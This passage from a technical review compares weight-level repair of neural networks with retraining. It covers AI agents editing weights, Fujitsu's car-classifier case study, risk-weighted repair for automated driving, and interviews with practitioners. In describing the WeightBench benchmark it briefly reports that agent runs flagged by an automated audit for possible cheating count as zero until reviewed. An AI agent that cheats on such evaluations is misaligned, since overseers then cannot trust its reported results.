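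A recovery score of 1.00 means that ResNet-50 is back to its original accuracy, with all its original errors. Arachne or fine-tuning on augmented images would try to fix those errors, but Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't address them. The 123 repairs are therefore good evidence that an agent can undo clean, structured damage, but very little evidence about whether editing weights is a good way to correct what a network has learned badly.

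Qwen's looping falls in between, because it was present before anyone tampered with the model but hid an ability the model already had.

### Requested corrections cost accuracy

Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, tested agents on errors that image classifiers had learned. In some tasks, the agent had to stop a network confusing two classes, and in others it had to fix misclassified sketches of one class. It received eight examples of the error and 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. In a further set of tasks, it had to move a concept, such as a bird species, to another class.

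Their main score is the share of targeted test errors fixed minus the share of other predictions broken. For Astra on normally trained networks, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 on the five correction tasks. Because the two shares have different denominators, an edit can score well and still lower overall accuracy. Averaged over all the requests, accuracy on the full test set ended three to four points below that of the unedited network.

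The edits were also quite crude. Astra changed the final layer in 291 of 292 cases and Claude in 296 of 308, mostly by strengthening one class and weakening another for images with certain features. The first edit usually made most of the repair and did the most damage, part of which later edits undid. Ropinski and Kranz also trained networks in advance to be easier to edit, much as Editable Training does. This raised Astra's average score from 0.63 to 0.74, but accuracy still fell.

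*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests AI agents on 13 repair tasks, including repetitive or sycophantic language models and failing control programs. A perfect score is 1, and a 10% drop on unrelated tests lowers the score by a fifth. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57 on the nine tasks it attempted. Marasini and colleagues report that the agents largely failed to fix behaviour without collateral damage, but give no separate figures for that damage. On language models, no agent's repair came close to one fitted by gradients. The scores are lower bounds, because any run that the automatic audit flagged for possible cheating counts as zero until someone reviews it.

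### Matching fine-tuning until the wording changes

The most favourable comparison with fine-tuning comes from Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They asked agents to teach a small Qwen model six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, from 16 examples each. The experiment did not involve repairing faults.

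In the runs that finished, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 88.5% accuracy and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 90.4%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples gave 86.5%, and LoRA gave 87.9%. Fable typically changed only about 8,500 weights. The agents sometimes ran out of turns, whereas fine-tuning always finished. With unfinished runs included, Opus's accuracy fell to 80.5%.

The agents had another advantage, since they already knew the tasks and could write extra examples. When Skianis and Likas limited the agents to the 16 examples provided, Fable dropped to 79.5% on the one split tested, while the gradient methods scored 85.5% to 87.5%.

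A larger weakness was sensitivity to rewording. When the same task came in a question-and-answer format, accuracy after Fable's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% after gradient training of a single matrix and 89% for the unedited model with the 16 examples in its prompt. Such a drop is likely for some of the edits because, of the 87 that Skianis and Likas could read from the weights, 32 were small detectors for the prompt format that switch on the new behaviour.

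Showing the agent four wordings and scoring it on all of them raised average accuracy across the wordings from 32% to 78%. Accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights, nearly 2% of the model.

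## Reports from companies and practitioners

Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company that helped develop NeuRecover, has also tried neuron-level repair on car photographs it had collected with security applications in mind. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, by Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, describes this proof of concept. According to the press release *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception* (2023), from Fujitsu's research partner, the National Institute of Informatics, the experiments took place in autumn 2022 and the paper was scheduled for a conference in March 2023.

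### A car classifier at Fujitsu

The team built a network with 28 layers that sorts cars into seven classes, and divided 10,186 photographs into training, validation, repair and test sets. In the first two experiments, the repairs targeted errors on photographs of partly hidden cars and of cars seen from the front or back. A third experiment simulated drift, a change in the incoming data after training, by making front and back views rare in the training set and common in the repair set.

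NeuRecover needs a copy of the network from earlier in its training, and nobody had kept one. The team therefore used a simplified version, NeuRecoverLite, which compares failures with correct images instead:

$$W^* = (B_{\text{fail}} \cap F_{\text{fail}}) \setminus (B_{\text{correct}} \cap F_{\text{correct}})$$

B lists the weights with the largest backward impact, and F lists those with the largest forward impact. The tool selects weights that are in both B and F for the failures, but not in both for the correct images. This gave between 16 and 309 weights in the settings the paper describes in detail. A particle swarm then searches for new values for these weights. Half of its candidates start from the old values, which makes regressions less likely.

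Nakagawa and colleagues found two requirements among customers and wanted to meet the stricter one, that a repair must not break any correct prediction in the repaired group. They explain that many customers are not IT experts and may expect the same of a neural network as of ordinary software.

For front and back views, they found settings that met this requirement, with and without drift, but overall accuracy hardly rose. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid regressions in the group. They think this is because cars can be hidden in so many ways. When they tried to rule out regressions on both the training and the test data, the number of repaired images fell to "0 or 1", and in some runs the weights barely changed. This is weak evidence for the method, because leaving the network alone would also have met the requirement.

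The absence of regressions is also uncertain, because the team tried 66 combinations of settings by hand, ran each ten times and reported the runs with the fewest regressions. Another batch of photographs might well reveal some. If the test set had contained 300 correctly classified front and back views and the repair had broken none of them, the true break rate could still be as high as 1%. Nakagawa and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee the behaviour on unknown images, but argue that a guarantee for known ones is still worth having because a customer may want assurance that known problems are gone. Their conclusion that they showed how to "completely suppress regression" goes too far, given what happened with the hidden cars.

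They did not report retraining the network on the same failures. They describe retraining as the usual fix but object that it needs suitable data and doesn't always correct the intended defect. They may be right, but the case study doesn't show whether retraining would have corrected more of the network's errors on cars or introduced more new ones.

### What the team had to adjust

Most of the work went into the score that guides the search. Leaving aside a term for the size of the loss, it was

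$$\text{fitness} = \frac{\text{failures fixed}}{\text{all failures}} + \alpha\,\frac{\text{correct images kept}}{\text{correct images sampled}}$$

Raising α from 4 to 6 reduced the number of regressions, but also the number of repairs. Like RepTran's score, this score averages within each set, so an α of 6 doesn't make a regression count six times as much as a fix. With 500 sampled images, each regression lowers the score by 6/500 = 0.012. If there are 50 failures, each fix raises it by 1/50 = 0.02, so the search would still accept one regression for one fix. A regression outweighs a fix only when there are more than 83 failures.

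The same arithmetic explains why the team got more regressions after doubling the sample to 1,000 correct images, when it had expected better protection. The larger sample halved the penalty for each regression to 0.006. Doubling α as well would have kept the penalty the same.

For the drift experiment, they added a harsher rule that set the fitness to zero if even one sampled image broke. Under this rule, a candidate that changes nothing beats one that fixes every failure and breaks a single image. It is therefore not surprising that the search found few repairs. They also removed the reward for lowering the loss on images that were already correct, because it could distract the search from the failures. (As printed, the loss term rewards a higher loss. This must be a slip, since the text says the opposite.)

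The number of weights changed also mattered. With drift, changing 32 caused fewer regressions than changing 16, 53 or 76. Nakagawa and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing the number, so an engineer with another network would have to search for it again.

Their score also counts every fix equally, which favours failures that are easy to fix or that resemble many others. Nothing in the score directs the search towards a rare, difficult case, even if that case matters most to a company.

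### Ranking driving errors by danger

Carmakers have a way to decide which errors deserve priority, because safety analysis already requires them to ask what each error could lead to. The National Institute of Informatics points to standards for automated driving that call for this kind of analysis. A slide from the same project, the National Institute of Informatics' *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術* ("AI repair technology for the safety of automated driving"), gives two examples:

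| Error | Situation | Possible result | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian classified as motorcyclist | Pedestrian in front of the car | The car doesn't brake and hits the pedestrian | 5 | 4% | yes |
| Motorcyclist classified as pedestrian | Vehicle close behind | The car brakes needlessly and the vehicle behind hits it | 3 | 35% | no |

The figures may only be illustrative, but they show why a plain count of regressions can mislead a carmaker. The two errors confuse the same two classes in opposite directions, so a repair that moves the boundary between those classes reduces one error and increases the other.

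A working group with members from car companies turned this idea into a prototype benchmark, which sorts 12 types of error into three risk levels and combines them into one score. With such a score, a repair can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose missing a pedestrian counts 10 points and confusing a bus with a train counts 1. A repair that fixes 10 missed pedestrians but causes 50 new bus-train confusions gains 100 points and loses 50, although the network gets 40 more images wrong.

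In *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues (2023) used requirements from industrial partners to test DISTRREP, the neuron-level method that merges its patches by risk. On three networks and a set of driving images, DISTRREP was more effective than retraining and than repair methods that ignored risk.

DISTRREP looks much worse when every error counts the same. In a comparison of sixteen methods by You and colleagues, it was in the lowest group for accuracy. The researchers set it to prioritise certain classes, such as vehicles in CIFAR-10, but measured repairs across all classes. The contrast suggests that targeted editing is more useful to a company that can specify which errors it most wants to avoid. However, DISTRREP's own developers reported the favourable result, and retraining can also give dangerous errors more weight, for example through the loss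 function.

The driving experiments used stored images, not cars on the road. In March 2023 the institute was still planning demonstrations with individual companies. HUDD's retraining of a gaze classifier from the sensor maker IEE, the best industrial example of network-level repair in driving, was also tested on stored images. Neither the driving experiments nor the HUDD test shows what happened to a product after a repair.

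### How practitioners correct their models

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 companies and public organisations, all with at least three years of experience. Each had to take over a classifier that an intern had supposedly built to tell blind people which room they were in. The researchers had planted flaws in the example images. For instance, cats appeared in every picture of certain rooms, and the living rooms mistaken for bedrooms contained sofas that looked like beds.

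The practitioners proposed many corrections, each followed by retraining, but none suggested finding and editing individual weights. Some would mirror or rotate the training images or change their contrast. Others would collect pictures of unusual beds, or mask the cats so the network could not rely on them. The more experienced ones would also change the architecture, or adjust the loss function to penalise errors more heavily in the classes where the network performed worst.

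Only three of the 18 would test their explanation of a failure before acting on it, for example by covering part of an image and checking whether the answer changed. The others would make a correction, retrain and see if the results improved. Supporters of neuron-level repair want to avoid this trial and error, but editing weights can also require a lot of it, as in Fujitsu's 660 runs.

Practitioners also had no precise way to judge how serious an error was. Several left the decision to clients or domain experts. One would tolerate dining rooms labelled as living rooms as long as the network found the kitchens. A requirement like that suits a targeted repair, but someone has to state it before anyone can decide how to balance fixes against regressions.

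The scenario provides little evidence about regressions, because the classifier had not been released and no users depended on its old answers. The practitioners' answers were also hypothetical. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) describes an actual correction. One of the four interviewees, all academic researchers, had a model that was especially inaccurate on names associated with a certain ethnicity. The researcher found more datasets with many such names and retrained the model. This is ordinary network-level repair for a gap in the training data, but the account includes no figures for the improvement or for any new errors on other names.

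Companies notice regressions once a system is in use. For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) surveyed practitioners, receiving 87 responses, and interviewed seven senior practitioners. They identify two major problems in running tests: regressions in model performance, and components so entangled that a change to one affects the rest.

### Why published repair methods go unused

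*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from various fields about testing models that keep changing. The main difficulties included regressions, collecting test data, and differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in live use.

The later comparison by You and colleagues, which shares three authors with the interview study, cites that study for two reasons why industry hasn't adopted published repair methods. Practitioners doubt that the methods work, because researchers have tested them on different datasets and sometimes with improper setups. They also fear that a method designed to correct errors will harm the model's robustness, fairness or compatibility with its previous version. Some also care about running time and whether a method works on their kind of model.

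Both concerns are reasonable, and the comparison confirmed much of the second. But they apply to published methods of both kinds, including those that retrain on augmented data. Ordinary retraining can cause the same kinds of harm, and engineers use it anyway, so fear of side effects can't fully explain why they retrain instead of editing weights.

Balayn and colleagues give a simpler reason. Most of the practitioners they interviewed did not know the research existed. The only tools from the literature that anyone mentioned were some methods for explaining a model's answers and TensorBoard, a common program for monitoring training. The interviews also give little evidence that practitioners worry about other properties. Only two of the 18 mentioned that the network might fail when lighting or other conditions changed, although the scenario contained strong hints of this.

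Both explanations can be true, since the studies asked different people about different situations. Developers who update live systems have more reason to think about regressions than people discussing an unreleased model. Neither sample is large or random enough to estimate how many companies have tried editing weights. Balayn and colleagues, for example, found participants through their own contacts and professional networks.

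Existing routines probably also matter. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining as scheduled and automated. A company that already retrains every week can add the latest failures to its training data with little extra work, and the data will still include them when it trains later versions. An edit to the weights is lost if the next version is trained from scratch, and may fade if training continues from the edited network. Someone would then have to repeat the edit and its tests after each update.

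Engineers can also correct a network's outputs without changing its weights. An earlier version of the same study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), reports that companies rely on handwritten rules and human review to keep their models dependable. Some of Balayn's practitioners suggested similar rules for the room classifier, such as changing an uncertain "dining room" to "kitchen" when the picture shows something that looks like an oven. Such a rule can still be wrong, but it affects only the cases that meet its conditions, and an engineer can remove it quickly.
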